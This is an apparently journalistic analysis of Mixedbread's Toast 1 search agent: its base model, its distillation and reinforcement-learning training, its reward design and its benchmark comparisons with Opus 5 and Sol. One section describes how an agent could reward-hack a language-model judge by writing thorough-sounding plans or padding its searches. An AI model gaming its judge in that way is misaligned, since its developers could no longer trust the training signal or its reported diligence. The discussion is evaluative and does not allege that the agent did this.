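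LightOn's *Agent-ModernColBERT* explains that in the standard harness, GPT-5 could read only the opening of each document the engine returned. In that harness, the two engines' results differed by four questions out of 830, which could easily be chance, though GPT-5 made fewer calls with Mixedbread Search (16.2 against 19.3). Letting GPT-5 open full documents raised its score with Mixedbread Search by more than 10 points, so the harness mattered much more than the choice between these two engines.

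MADQA is a test of 500 questions about 800 PDFs. Gemini 3 Pro scored nearly 10 points higher with Mixedbread Search than with Google's own file search. The best system on the test at the time, with 91.7%, was Button, which the company Distyl AI built by combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with Mixedbread Search and its own harness. This is a good sign for the engine, because Button was built without Mixedbread's tuning, but there is no score for Button with a different engine. Lichtenberg and Shakir later reported 93.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash with a beta of Mixedbread's agentic search.

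On OfficeQA Pro, which uses financial documents including US Treasury bulletins, Mixedbread Search closed 89% of the gap between Codex with its own file tools and Codex with the right documents supplied. It also cut the number of tool calls from 34.5 to 17.4 and the time per question from 3.6 minutes to 2.4. However, the baseline had no dedicated search engine, so the results are little evidence of how Codex would do with a rival engine.

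The three oracle scores are not equally comparable. On OfficeQA Pro, the oracle is Codex itself, so the gap reflects the search. On MADQA, the oracle is a human expert with the right documents, so part of the gap may come from Gemini's reading and reasoning. For BrowseComp-Plus, Mixedbread took the 93.5% from the benchmark's original paper, so the gap is between scores from separate experiments.

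### How much a weaker engine costs an agent

LightOn's results show what happened when GPT-5 answered the BrowseComp-Plus questions with weaker engines. The table adds Mixedbread's result in the same standard harness.

| Engine | Type | Correct answers | Searches per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | Keyword | 57.59% | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-Embed-8B | Single-vector | 71.69% | 21.7 |
| Reason-ModernColBERT | Late interaction | 79.52% | 19.3 |
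| Mixedbread Search | Late interaction | 80.00% | 16.2 |

GPT-5 searched more often with BM25 than with Mixedbread Search, but its accuracy was still 22 points lower. Even a capable agent cannot fully make up for a poor engine by searching more. Toast 1 would probably lose accuracy on BM25 too, and its limit on rounds gives it fewer chances to adjust its queries.

LightOn's free model almost matched Mixedbread's engine in this harness, so the table does not show that an agent needs Mixedbread's. A strong single-vector model may also be good enough for many purposes, since the Gemini 3 Flash agent lost only about 3 points when it used Voyage instead of Wholembed.

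### Connecting Toast 1 to another engine

Toast 1 can use almost any engine that a program can query. A developer writes a function that sends a query to the engine and returns chunks, and gives it to Toast 1 as a tool. Mixedbread's developer guide includes an example for BM25. Toast 1 can also search the web and use tools that other companies provide through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to outside software.

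The wording of the search tool's description affects the results. Toast 1 learned to write full-sentence questions, which suit semantic search but not BM25. For BM25, Mixedbread recommends telling the model that the tool matches keywords and that it should "write only keyword-heavy queries". The company says this "helped a lot" but does not give a number.

The developer also has to supply equivalents of Mixedbread's other tools, or do without them. If a company connected only a semantic search tool, for example, Toast 1 would lack the exact matching it used to confirm the employment figures in the sample run.

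### What Mixedbread has published on other engines

In its launch post, Mixedbread says it did "thorough testing" to ensure that Toast 1 stays competitive with frontier models "no matter the provided index". It doesn't name the engines it tested or give scores, and its developer guide and changelog have no scores either. Prime Intellect confirms that Toast 1 can use other engines, but its case study has no results for them.

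Mixedbread's statement compares Toast 1 with frontier models on the same index. The company says Toast 1 works best with Mixedbread Search and does not promise that it will find as much with BM25. The statement could be true even if Toast 1's scores fell sharply on another engine, as long as those of Opus 5 and Sol fell about as much.

The launch comparison doesn't show whether Toast 1 needs Mixedbread's engine. Mixedbread says every model searched the same index on BrowseComp-Plus and on OfficeQA Pro, so no model had a better engine than the others. But Toast 1 had trained on Mixedbread's engine and tools, while Opus 5 and Sol presumably had not. Toast 1 would lose that advantage on an unfamiliar engine, and nobody outside Mixedbread can tell how much of its score depends on that training.

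A company that wants to keep its current engine would need to run its own test, with Toast 1 and a frontier model searching the same index. Adding late interaction to the engine could improve Toast 1's chances of doing well. The company could not use Wholembed v3 for this, because Mixedbread offers the model only with Silo, saying that its vectors need a store built for them. According to Hugging Face, several other databases, including Qdrant, Weaviate, Vespa and Milvus, can store and search late-interaction vectors from open models. Elasticsearch and OpenSearch cannot search with MaxSim directly, but they can use it to re-sort the results of an ordinary search, so a company that uses either one could add late interaction without replacing its engine.

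## How was Toast 1 trained?

Mixedbread made Toast 1 by training an existing open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to search. The company's launch post doesn't name that model or describe the training. Most of what is public comes from Prime Intellect's case study and a talk Lichtenberg and Shakir gave at a San Francisco conference that AI Engineer (2026) held from 29 June to 2 July, about six weeks before the release.

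### The base model

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in April 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download the model and train it further. The "35B" in its name means it has 35 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. "A3B" means that only about 3 billion of them are active, or used, for any one token.

The model does this with a design called a mixture of experts. Its layers contain many small blocks of parameters, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. According to NVIDIA's catalogue page *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*, the model has 40 layers. The router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and one additional expert, which is shared, processes every token.

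Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter. That comes to about 6 billion operations for this model, compared with 70 billion for one that uses all 35 billion parameters. The gain in speed is smaller than this roughly twelvefold reduction, because some of the work doesn't depend on the number of active parameters. The whole model must also be held in memory, which takes about 70 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter. The reduction still matters because a search agent reads tens of thousands of tokens in a run.

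Lichtenberg said the team chose a very small model to make the agent faster. Prime Intellect says Mixedbread picked this particular model for its architecture, its wide community support and its good performance before any further training.

Alibaba Cloud promoted the model mainly for coding. It scored 73.4 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. That was close to the 75.0 scored by Qwen3.5-27B, an older model that uses all its 27 billion parameters for every token. It trailed the older model by more on WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from the web, scoring 60.1 against 66.4. Mixedbread therefore started from a strong coding model that had more room to improve at search.

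Alibaba Cloud also recommends that agents retain the model's thinking from all earlier turns. Toast 1 works without thinking, so it had to learn to plan its searches in the brief notes it writes before its tool calls.

### Agents that search in keywords

In the talk, Shakir showed a query an agent wrote during one of Mixedbread's benchmark runs. It began "Senator woman questions billionaires not at company" and went on "then ok thank you staff will check hearing". The agent was apparently looking for a moment in a congressional hearing, and it guessed words that the transcript might contain instead of describing the moment.

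A query like this could work with grep or BM25, but it is a poor fit for semantic search because it doesn't make clear who questioned whom or about what. A late-interaction engine also adds each query vector's best match to the score, so "thank you" and "staff" count too, and almost any hearing would match those.

Shakir gave three explanations for the habit:

- Developers train models heavily on coding, where an agent looks through files with grep and does well by guessing many possible strings.
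- They also train models to use web search, which suits the way people search, and people tend to type keywords.
- Common benchmarks for search engines, such as BEIR and NanoBEIR, contain many short queries built around names, which favour BM25.

All three are plausible, and a base model promoted for coding fits the first. But the speakers presented no experiment to test them.

Other researchers have found that having a model reword a query sometimes hurts the search. *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) tested searches for documents that don't openly state what makes them relevant. In one set-up, GPT-5.2 rewrote each query before a semantic engine ran it. On a task to find other texts by the same author, rewriting cut nDCG@10 from 0.164 to 0.027. The researchers suspect that GPT-5.2 kept the text's topic but lost its style. But on a task about congressional hearings, rewriting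 raised the score from 0.059 to 0.084.

To discourage keyword-style queries, Mixedbread first changed the instructions in its harness. It asks the model for one concise sentence describing what the agent is looking for, instead of asking for a search query, which Lichtenberg thinks leads the model to write keywords. The instructions also include examples of good queries. The agent is still meant to use keywords and patterns for grep.

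Toast 1 follows this division in the sample run on retail and healthcare jobs. All seven of its semantic queries are complete questions, and both of its grep queries are patterns. The run can't show how much of this behavior comes from the instructions and how much from training.

### Copying a larger model

The first stage of training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples. A larger model, the teacher, provided the examples for Toast 1. In the usual form of this method, the teacher carries out searches, and training makes the small model more likely to write what the teacher wrote at each point:

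loss = −sum, over the teacher's tokens, of log p(token | everything before it)

Here p is the probability that the small model gives to the teacher's token. The loss falls as these probabilities rise. For a search agent, the tokens would include the plans, the tool calls and the final ranking, so the small model quickly learns the form of a good search.

Copying has two weaknesses. The small model learns only from situations the teacher encountered, so it may not recover from a mistake the teacher never made. It can also learn the teacher's bad habits. If the teacher was a general model, it probably tended to write keyword queries too, and Mixedbread would have needed its careful instructions to get good examples from it.

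### Learning from its own searches

The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model runs its own searches, a scoring program gives each search a reward, and training makes the choices in high-scoring searches more likely. This lets the model learn from its own mistakes, and it may find strategies the teacher didn't use.

Mixedbread has not said which algorithm it used to train Toast 1. According to its changelog, the company had earlier trained a reranker with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. Prime-rl, the software Mixedbread used for Toast 1, can also score runs in groups. Suppose the agent makes four attempts at one question and earns rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. In GRPO's basic form, each run's advantage is its reward minus the group's average of 0.6, so the advantages are +0.3, 0, 0 and −0.3. Training makes the choices in the first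 run more likely and those in the last run less likely, while the two average runs have no effect.

### Rewarding the list and the search

Mixedbread's reward has two parts, one for the list of passages that the agent submits and one for how it searched.

| Part | What it scores | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval reward | How many of the relevant passages the list contains, and how high it ranks them | Recall and nDCG |
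| Retrieval reward | Whether all the passages are relevant and their order is plausible | A language model as judge |
| Trajectory reward | Choice of tools, efficiency, natural sentences in semantic queries, and too little or too much exploration | A language model as judge |

Recall and nDCG compare the list with passages labelled as correct in advance. These labels are often incomplete, so an agent can lose points for returning a relevant passage that nobody labelled. On a task about tweets, Tchuindjo and colleagues asked a model to check unlabelled results from several search systems, and the average number of relevant tweets per query rose from 11.7 to 16.6. With the added labels, GPT-5.2's search agent scored 0.226 instead of 0.155. During training, a judge that reads the passages can give credit for relevant ones that nobody labelled.

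Rewarding a model only for the list it returns can teach it to find documents. T-Tech trained its agent T-Search from the same base model, with recall as the only reward in the reinforcement learning stage, and reports a gain of 19.8 points over the base. But recall doesn't reflect how many tool calls a search takes, so a run with six calls and a run with 20 get the same score if they return the same list. If all the runs in a group return equally good lists, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Scoring the search itself can still favour the shorter run.

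The list score can also reinforce bad queries. An agent might write four useless keyword queries and one good full-sentence query, and still submit an excellent list because of the good one. If the whole run gets only one score, training would make all five queries more likely.

Rewarding only the search process would fail in a different way, because an agent could write sensible queries with suitable tools and still miss the evidence. Mixedbread therefore has good reasons to combine the two rewards, but it hasn't published a comparison with a simpler reward.

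Training on nDCG may also have helped Toast 1 in Mixedbread's launch comparison, which uses nDCG@10 to score ranked lists. Opus 5 and Sol are general models and presumably had much less training in producing such lists. Some of Toast 1's score may therefore reflect skill at ranking rather than at finding evidence.

### How an agent could game the judge

Reinforcement learning increases any behavior that earns reward, including behavior the developer didn't want, a problem often called reward hacking. A model judge is vulnerable to this because it scores how a search looks in writing. An agent could learn to write plans that sound thorough, or to add a few unnecessary searches that the judge mistakes for diligence. If the judge also reads the agent's explanation of its ranking, a persuasive explanation could raise the score of a poor ranking.

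The requirement for natural sentences is especially easy to meet without searching well. The query in the sample run that nearly repeated the user's question was a well-formed sentence, so a judge that looked only at phrasing would have approved it. This doesn't show that Toast 1 gamed its judge.

Mixedbread's design offers some protection. Fluent writing can't raise recall or nDCG, because these depend on fixed labels. Recall would also fall if the agent submitted only one safe passage so that the judge would find everything in its list relevant. The judge checks specific criteria, which probably leaves less room for error than giving a single overall mark.

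The process score has no such check against labels. If the agent learned to get high scores from the judge without searching better, it would probably waste searches and cost more to run. This would not directly inflate the launch scores, because nDCG@10 doesn't measure how the agent searched.

### Prime Intellect's software

Mixedbread used two of Prime Intellect's open-source tools, prime-rl and verifiers. Prime-rl runs the reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect's *Overview* divides the work among three programs, which for Toast 1 would operate as follows:

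1. The inference server runs the current version of the model.
2. The orchestrator starts searches, collects the finished runs with their rewards, calculates the advantages and groups the runs into batches.
3. The trainer uses each batch to adjust the model's parameters, and the orchestrator passes the new parameters to the inference server.

Lichtenberg and Shakir call their method "on-policy", which strictly means that the model learns only from runs by its current version. Prime-rl relaxes this to avoid leaving expensive chips idle while the slowest searches finish. As of April 2026, its default allowed runs from a version up to two training steps old, according to Prime Intellect's documentation. To correct for the difference, it gives each token this weight:

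weight = min(π / μ, δ) × advantage

Here π is the probability the current model gives to the token, and μ is the probability given by the older version that generated it. The limit δ prevents a single token from having too much influence. Mixedbread may have changed the default, but with a gap of two steps, the data would still come from nearly the same model.

The Verifiers software connects the agent to this training loop. Older versions tied the tasks closely to the harness, the program that runs the model. Prime Intellect's *verifiers v1*, announced in July 2026, separates the tasks and their scoring from the harness. A server between the harness and the model records every message, so Mixedbread could use its existing harness without rewriting it.

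The harness's pruning tool complicates training because, after the model removes a chunk, the text it reads no longer continues the text it read before. Prime Intellect describes how Verifiers v1 can split a run into branches and train on each one separately when an agent summarises its context. This would presumably work for pruning too.

### The training data

According to Prime Intellect, Mixedbread trained Toast 1 on its proprietary data. Prime Intellect lists finance, law, healthcare, banking and coding among the model's uses, and says the model works well in areas its training didn't cover. Prime Intellect doesn't specify which areas the training covered or give separate results for covered and uncovered areas.

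According to Mixedbread's developer guide, the practice tasks used tools with simple inputs such as text, numbers and short lists. Mixedbread advises developers to keep their own tools similar, which suggests that complicated inputs could cause trouble.

Mixedbread hasn't published the size of the data set, the source of the questions and labels, the weight of each part of the reward, the number of training runs or the computing cost. It also hasn't named the teacher or the judge. Outside researchers therefore can't repeat the training.

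Two other omissions matter more to a buyer. Mixedbread hasn't given a score for the base model in the same harness before training, although T-Tech did so for T-Search, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the training added. Mixedbread also hasn't said whether it kept the training data separate from the benchmarks in its launch comparison, although it described such a precaution for Wholembed v3. If Toast 1 was trained on similar questions or the same documents, its scores on those benchmarks could overstate how well it would do on a customer's files.

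### An early result on congressional hearings

Lichtenberg reported one result for the trained agent before its release, an nDCG@10 of 0.4 on the congressional hearings task from OBLIQ-Bench. The best search system in the benchmark's paper, an agent using GPT-5.2, scored 0.183.

The task has 254 queries and 213,650 transcript passages, with one correct passage per query. The queries read like someone's vague memory of an exchange, describing its mood or a rhetorical move but leaving out names, dates, committees and exact wording. BM25 never placed the correct passage in its first ten results.

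Each query has one correct passage, so its score is 1 if the agent ranks that passage first, 0.63 if second and 0.29 if tenth. An average of 0.4 means Mixedbread's agent found the passage for at least about 40% of the queries, or roughly 100 of them if it ran the full set. The GPT-5.2 agent found 47 and nearly always ranked them first, so its weakness was finding passages rather than recognising them. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 scored 0.913 when asked to rank about 300 candidates that included the correct passage.

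Mixedbread's training was meant to improve this step, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The GPT-5.2 agent used Google's Gemini Embedding 2, a single-vector model, while Mixedbread's agent used the company's own late-interaction engine. In the same paper, a late-interaction model with only 149 million parameters scored 0.083 on this task without an agent, ahead of Gemini's 0.059, so the engine may account for a good part of the difference.

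Training on similar queries might also explain some of it. In *OBLIQ-IR*, Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter single-vector model on artificial queries in the benchmark's style. With a larger model re-sorting its results, it scored 0.281 on the hearings task, well above the GPT-5.2 agent, without searching in several steps. Mixedbread's 0.4 is higher still, but the company hasn't said whether it trained its agent on queries of this kind. The odd query about the senator suggests that Mixedbread's team was already studying such searches while developing the agent.

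Mixedbread also has a small connection to the benchmark. Tchuindjo and colleagues thank the company for donating some of their OpenAI credits and its employee Benjamin Clavié for commenting on a draft. Nothing suggests that this affected GPT-5.2's score, and the researchers published their data and code for others to check.

Lichtenberg gave no scores for the other four OBLIQ-Bench tasks. On one of them, finding texts by the same author, the GPT-5.2 agent scored lower than a single search with Gemini (0.061 against 0.164). Mixedbread called the 0.4 an intermediate result and did not include OBLIQ-Bench in its launch post, so the finished Toast 1's score on that task is unknown.

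## Does it find documents as well as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol?

Toast 1 finds documents about as well as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol when scores are averaged over the three tests in Mixedbread's launch comparison. But on each test, one of the two larger models scores higher than Toast 1. Opus 5 is clearly better at picking one useful document out of many misleading ones, and Sol is better at finding pages in old financial reports. Mixedbread ran all the tests itself in August 2026.

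### BrowseComp-Plus: following a trail of clues

One BrowseComp-Plus question asks for the title of a publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three co-authors, one of them an assistant professor in West Bengal and another with a PhD. The answer is a paper on the science of bread making. An agent needs the paper and the staff pages of two co-authors to confirm the answer.

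Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026, *BrowseComp-Plus*) built the test from BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions. Agents normally answer those questions by searching the live web, which changes over time, so the researchers made a fixed collection of documents instead. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer, and asked it for web pages that supported each clue. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking these pages and looking for better ones, and 830 questions passed.

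The researchers also added pages that look relevant but aren't. To find them, they had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones and collected the pages Google returned for those. The finished collection has 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, which support some part of the answer, and 2.9 of them contain the answer itself.

A single search with the full question finds very little. The best engine that Chen and colleagues tried this way scored 0.203 on nDCG@10, and BM25 scored 0.016. Toast 1, Opus 5 and Sol all reach about 0.8 by searching in several steps, though they used a different engine.

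### OfficeQA Pro: finding the right page of a Treasury Bulletin

The software company Databricks built OfficeQA Pro from US Treasury Bulletins and described it in *OfficeQA Pro* (2026). The Treasury published these bulletins monthly from 1939 to 1982 and quarterly after that. Each is 100 to 200 pages long, and those from before 1996 are scanned from paper. The collection contains 89,000 pages and more than 26 million numbers, many of them in tables with nested headings and long footnotes.

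The test has 133 questions. A search agent can easily find a page that is nearly right, because the same table appears in issue after issue and the Treasury often revised its figures later. In Databricks' own version of the test, agents have to answer the questions, and the leading agents of March 2026 got 34.1% right on average. Mixedbread scores only whether the agent finds the evidence pages. (OfficeQA Pro V2, which Mixedbread used to test Sol with Toast 1 as a subagent, is a separate set of questions.)

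### LongSeal: one useful document among misleading ones

LongSeal, from *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), has 254 questions written so that an ordinary web search would return conflicting or unhelpful results. Each question comes with one document that contains or implies the answer and up to 50 that look relevant but don't help. Some of these misleading documents come from searches limited to pages from before 2023, so they may give an outdated answer. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to filter out any misleading documents that might give away the right answer.

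In the original test, the model receives the useful document mixed in with 12, 20 or 30 misleading ones and has to answer the question without searching. Mixedbread turned this into a search test, where the agent must find the useful document in an index and rank it.

Only one document counts for each question, so Opus 5's average of 0.777 means it ranked that document in its top ten for at least 78% of questions.

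### What the scores measure

On all three tests, the agent submits a ranked list of documents and Mixedbread calculates its nDCG@10. If a BrowseComp-Plus question has six evidence documents, an agent that puts four of them at the top of its list scores 0.78. Putting five at the top raises the score to 0.89.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have left some relevant documents unlabelled, since nobody could check all 100,195 against every question. This could lower every agent's score, though not necessarily by the same amount.

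### How RRF ×3 merges three rankings

Mixedbread lists Toast 1 twice, once at its default setting and once as "RRF ×3", which merges three rankings into one. The method comes from Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*. It ignores any relevance scores and uses only each document's position:

RRF score of d = sum, over the rankings, of 1 / (k + position of d)

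The constant k is 60 in the original paper, which found that the exact value made little difference. A document missing from a ranking gets nothing from it. Suppose three runs of an agent rank three documents as follows:

| Document | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | RRF score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1st | Missing | Missing | 1/61 = 0.016 |
| B | 5th | 5th | 5th | 3/65 = 0.046 |
| C | Missing | 2nd | 2nd | 2/62 = 0.032 |

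The merged order is B, C, A. Document B comes first because all three runs found it, even though none ranked it above fifth. When k is 60 and each list has at most 31 documents, a document that appears in more lists always ranks above one that appears in fewer. Position only decides the order among documents that appear in the same number of lists.

This suits a search agent because it may write different queries each time it runs. If one run misses a relevant document, the other two may still find it, and they are less likely to pick the same irrelevant ones.

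Mixedbread doesn't explain where its three rankings come from. They probably come from running Toast 1 three times in parallel, since RRF ×3 costs two to three times as much as the default setting but takes only slightly longer. Fusion raised Toast 1's score by 6.6% on BrowseComp-Plus, 8.3% on OfficeQA Pro and 3.8% on LongSeal. Cormack and colleagues found a similar average gain of 4% to 5% over the best single ranking when they merged results from many different search systems.

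### The scores

Mixedbread ran Opus 5 and Sol at four levels of reasoning effort each. The table gives each model's best nDCG@10 on each test and the effort level that produced it.

| | BrowseComp-Plus | OfficeQA Pro | LongSeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toast 1, default | 0.805 | 0.491 | 0.682 |
| Toast 1, RRF ×3 | 0.857 | 0.531 | 0.708 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.789 (high) | 0.492 (high) | **0.777** (off) |
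| GPT-5.6 Sol | **0.863** (high) | **0.573** (high) | 0.617 (low) |

At its default setting, Toast 1 narrowly beats Opus 5 on BrowseComp-Plus, ties with it on OfficeQA Pro and clearly loses to it on LongSeal. It clearly beats Sol on LongSeal but loses to it on the other two. With RRF ×3, Toast 1 is well ahead of Opus 5 on BrowseComp-Plus and almost level with Sol.

The clearest results hold at every effort level. On LongSeal, Opus 5 beats RRF ×3 even at its worst level (0.736), and Sol does the same on OfficeQA Pro (0.547). Toast 1's default setting beats Sol at all four levels on LongSeal.

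### Which differences could be chance

Mixedbread doesn't publish margins of error, but we can estimate them roughly. Scores for single questions range from 0 to 1, and 0.4 is a reasonable guess at their standard deviation. With n questions, the 95% margin of error on an average score is about 1.96 × 0.4 / √n. The margin on the difference between two systems' averages is about the same if their scores on individual questions are moderately correlated.

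The next table gives Toast 1's lead or deficit, calculated before rounding, with differences larger than the margin in bold.

| | BrowseComp-Plus | OfficeQA Pro | LongSeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated margin | ±0.03 | ±0.07 | ±0.05 |
| Default against Opus 5 | +0.016 | −0.002 | **−0.095** |
| Default against Sol | **−0.059** | **−0.083** | **+0.065** |
| RRF ×3 against Opus 5 | **+0.068** | +0.039 | **−0.069** |
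| RRF ×3 against Sol | −0.006 | −0.042 | **+0.091** |

By this estimate, Toast 1's default setting matches Opus 5 on two tests and falls short on the third. It is clearly worse than Sol on two tests and clearly better on one. RRF ×3 can't be distinguished from Sol on BrowseComp-Plus or on OfficeQA Pro, which has only 133 questions.

### Why the two larger models do well on different tests

Other Anthropic and OpenAI models seem to differ in the same way as Opus 5 and Sol. On LongSeal, Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet 5 scored 0.663, ahead of Sol and far ahead of OpenAI's Terra and Luna. On OfficeQA Pro, even Luna slightly beat Opus 5, with a score of 0.498.

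Sol may have done poorly on LongSeal because it stopped searching after finding a plausible document early, and nearly every plausible document in that test is wrong. At high effort, Sol's median wait was 159 seconds on BrowseComp-Plus but only 12 on LongSeal, while Opus 5's fell much less, from 39 seconds to 28.

Strong reasoning doesn't protect a model from misleading documents. When Pham and colleagues gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 web search results for the same 254 questions, its share of correct answers fell from 22.4% to 11.0%. Opus 5 may be better at telling a document that answers the question from one that only covers the same topic. Thinking before each step can't be why Opus 5 does better, because it got its best LongSeal score with thinking off. Toast 1 also works without thinking, so its lower score there probably has another cause, such as its much smaller size.

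On BrowseComp-Plus, OpenAI's models may have an unfair advantage. Chen and colleagues warn that the test may favour pages that o3 finds easily, because o3 proposed the first set of evidence pages. They also suspect that some models were trained on the questions. Without any search, GPT-5 answered 26% of them correctly and o3 answered 20%, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 4. If Sol has also memorised some of the answers, it can search for them by name instead of working through the clues, which might explain part of its lead over Toast 1 and Opus 5 on this test.

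Sol's lead on OfficeQA Pro is less likely to come from memory. According to *OfficeQA Pro*, frontier models from early 2026, including Sol's predecessor GPT-5.4, answered fewer than 5% of its questions without the documents.

### Averages over the three tests

A developer usually has to choose one effort level in advance, so comparing the models at a fixed level is also useful. Opus 5 and Sol both have their best average at high effort.

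| | Mean nDCG@10 over three tests |
| --- | --- |
| Toast 1, RRF ×3 | 0.699 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 0.679 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0.675 |
| Toast 1, default | 0.659 |

Toast 1's default setting scores about 0.02 below the two larger models, and RRF ×3 scores about 0.02 above them. The estimated margin of error on these averages is about 0.03, so either difference could be due to chance.

The averages also hide differences between tests. LongSeal, where Opus 5 leads, is more relevant for searching a collection full of near-duplicates, such as successive drafts of one contract, and OfficeQA Pro for searching scanned financial tables. The averages give each test equal weight, although BrowseComp-Plus has six times as many questions as OfficeQA Pro.

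Prime Intellect's chart of averages over the same three tests gives Toast 1 a range of 0.69 to 0.73, while the scores in Mixedbread's launch post average 0.66 to 0.70. Both companies seem to be describing the same two settings, because the chart's cost for the upper figure, $0.08 per query, matches the average cost of RRF ×3. Prime Intellect doesn't explain why its scores are about 0.03 higher, but it may have used different runs. The launch post is the better source because it gives the score for each test.

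### How Toast 1 compares with cheaper models

For buyers who would use Toast 1 in place of Terra, Luna, Sonnet or Haiku, those models' scores matter more than the scores of Opus 5 and Sol. The launch comparison also includes four Chinese models. Each score below comes from the effort level at which the model scored best.

| | BrowseComp-Plus | OfficeQA Pro | LongSeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toast 1, default | **0.805** | 0.491 | 0.682 |
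| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.782 | **0.541** | 0.496 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.734 | 0.498 | 0.535 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.620 | 0.424 | 0.663 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.396 | 0.363 | 0.501 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.723 | 0.473 | 0.646 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.659 | 0.460 | 0.656 |
| Qwen (version not given) | 0.670 | 0.434 | **0.691** |
| DeepSeek (version not given) | 0.652 | 0.453 | 0.680 |

Toast 1 is the best all-round searcher in this group. Every other model scores well below it on at least one of BrowseComp-Plus and LongSeal. Toast 1 far outscores Haiku 4.5 on every test and Sonnet 5 on BrowseComp-Plus.

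Toast 1's result on OfficeQA Pro is weaker. Terra beats the default setting by 0.05 and is slightly ahead of RRF ×3, while Luna is level with the default setting. A company that already uses Terra to search financial documents therefore has no clear quality reason to switch.

Mixedbread says Toast 1 is "comfortably outperforming" models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. This is true on BrowseComp-Plus, where Toast 1 leads them by 0.08 and 0.15. On the other two tests, it leads them by 0.02 to 0.04, which could be due to chance.

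### More effort doesn't always help

Sol improved steadily on BrowseComp-Plus as its effort level rose:

| Sol's effort level | BrowseComp-Plus | LongSeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.775 | 0.549 |
| Low | 0.812 | 0.617 |
| Medium | 0.837 | 0.593 |
| High | 0.863 | 0.601 |

The BrowseComp-Plus scores show no sign of levelling off at the high setting, but Mixedbread stopped there, even though it tested Kimi K3 and DeepSeek at max. Sol has two higher levels, and if the trend continued, it would pull clearly ahead of RRF ×3 on this test. Their near-tie may therefore depend on the level Mixedbread chose.

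Raising Sol's effort above low did not improve its results on LongSeal. Pham and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier reasoning models on the hardest SealQA questions, where more thinking did not reliably improve the score and sometimes lowered it. If a model has already settled on the wrong document, more thinking may only give it more reasons to believe that document.

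Oddly, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both scored lower at low effort than with thinking off on all three tests. Opus 5 fell from 0.733 to 0.656 on BrowseComp-Plus, a drop far too large to be due to chance. Cost and waiting time also fell in all six cases, so the models probably searched less. The low setting may have reduced everything the models did, including tool calls, while turning thinking off didn't limit their searches.

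Using each rival's best effort level on each test favors the rivals, because it picks up lucky results as well as good ones, and Toast 1 has no effort levels to choose from. But it raises Sol's average by only 0.005 and Opus 5's by only 0.011 compared with using high effort on every test.

### The case for a shared search loop

Mixedbread ran every model in the same search loop over the same index. The main argument for this design is that it isolates the model's effect on the score. If Sol had used OpenAI's search tools and Toast 1 had used Mixedbread's, it would be unclear whether a difference in score came from the models or the tools.

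Chen and colleagues make the same argument for keeping the search engine and documents fixed. In their tests, switching from BM25 to a better search engine more than doubled the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. An effect that large would outweigh the differences between Toast 1 and its rivals.

A shared loop also matches how many customers would use these models, since a company that has built one search system wants to know which model to put in it. Mixedbread has published its harness code, so other people can inspect the loop and try rival models in it.

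### The case against it

The shared loop allows a fair comparison only if it suits every model about equally well, but it probably suits Toast 1 best. Mixedbread trained Toast 1 in its own harness, while Opus 5 and Sol presumably had to work out from the instructions how to use the harness's tools and submit a ranking.

The harness can greatly affect a model's score. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on practical office and software tasks. For nine of the models, changing the harness moved the average score by 5 to 9.5 points out of 100, and no harness was best for all ten. Sol's average ranged from 66.5 to 73.1. The tasks weren't search tests and the study had no Claude models, so these numbers don't apply directly to Mixedbread's tests. But if the harness mattered as much there, it could account for most of the gaps between Toast 1 and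 the two larger models.

The limit on rounds could be a particular handicap. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 and o3 did well on BrowseComp-Plus partly because they searched more than 20 times per question. Under the harness's default limit of four rounds, a model that usually reads one result before writing the next query would run out of rounds early. Mixedbread doesn't state what limit it used in the comparison.

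Letting each model use its maker's own harness might not make the comparison fairer or help the rivals. In Yao and colleagues' tests, Sol scored lower in OpenAI's Codex (69.8) than in Anthropic's Claude Code (71.6). It would be better to run each model in several harnesses over the same index and report its best result.

Until someone does that, Toast 1's losses are more reliable than its wins. Opus 5 won on LongSeal and Sol won on OfficeQA Pro in a loop built for Toast 1, so a different loop would be unlikely to put Toast 1 ahead. Toast 1's narrow win over Opus 5 on BrowseComp-Plus might disappear in a loop that suited Opus 5 better.

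### Only Toast 1 had fusion

Mixedbread merged three rankings for Toast 1 but used only one for every other model. The merging method, reciprocal rank fusion, works with any ranked lists, so Mixedbread could have merged three runs of Sol or Opus 5 in the same way.

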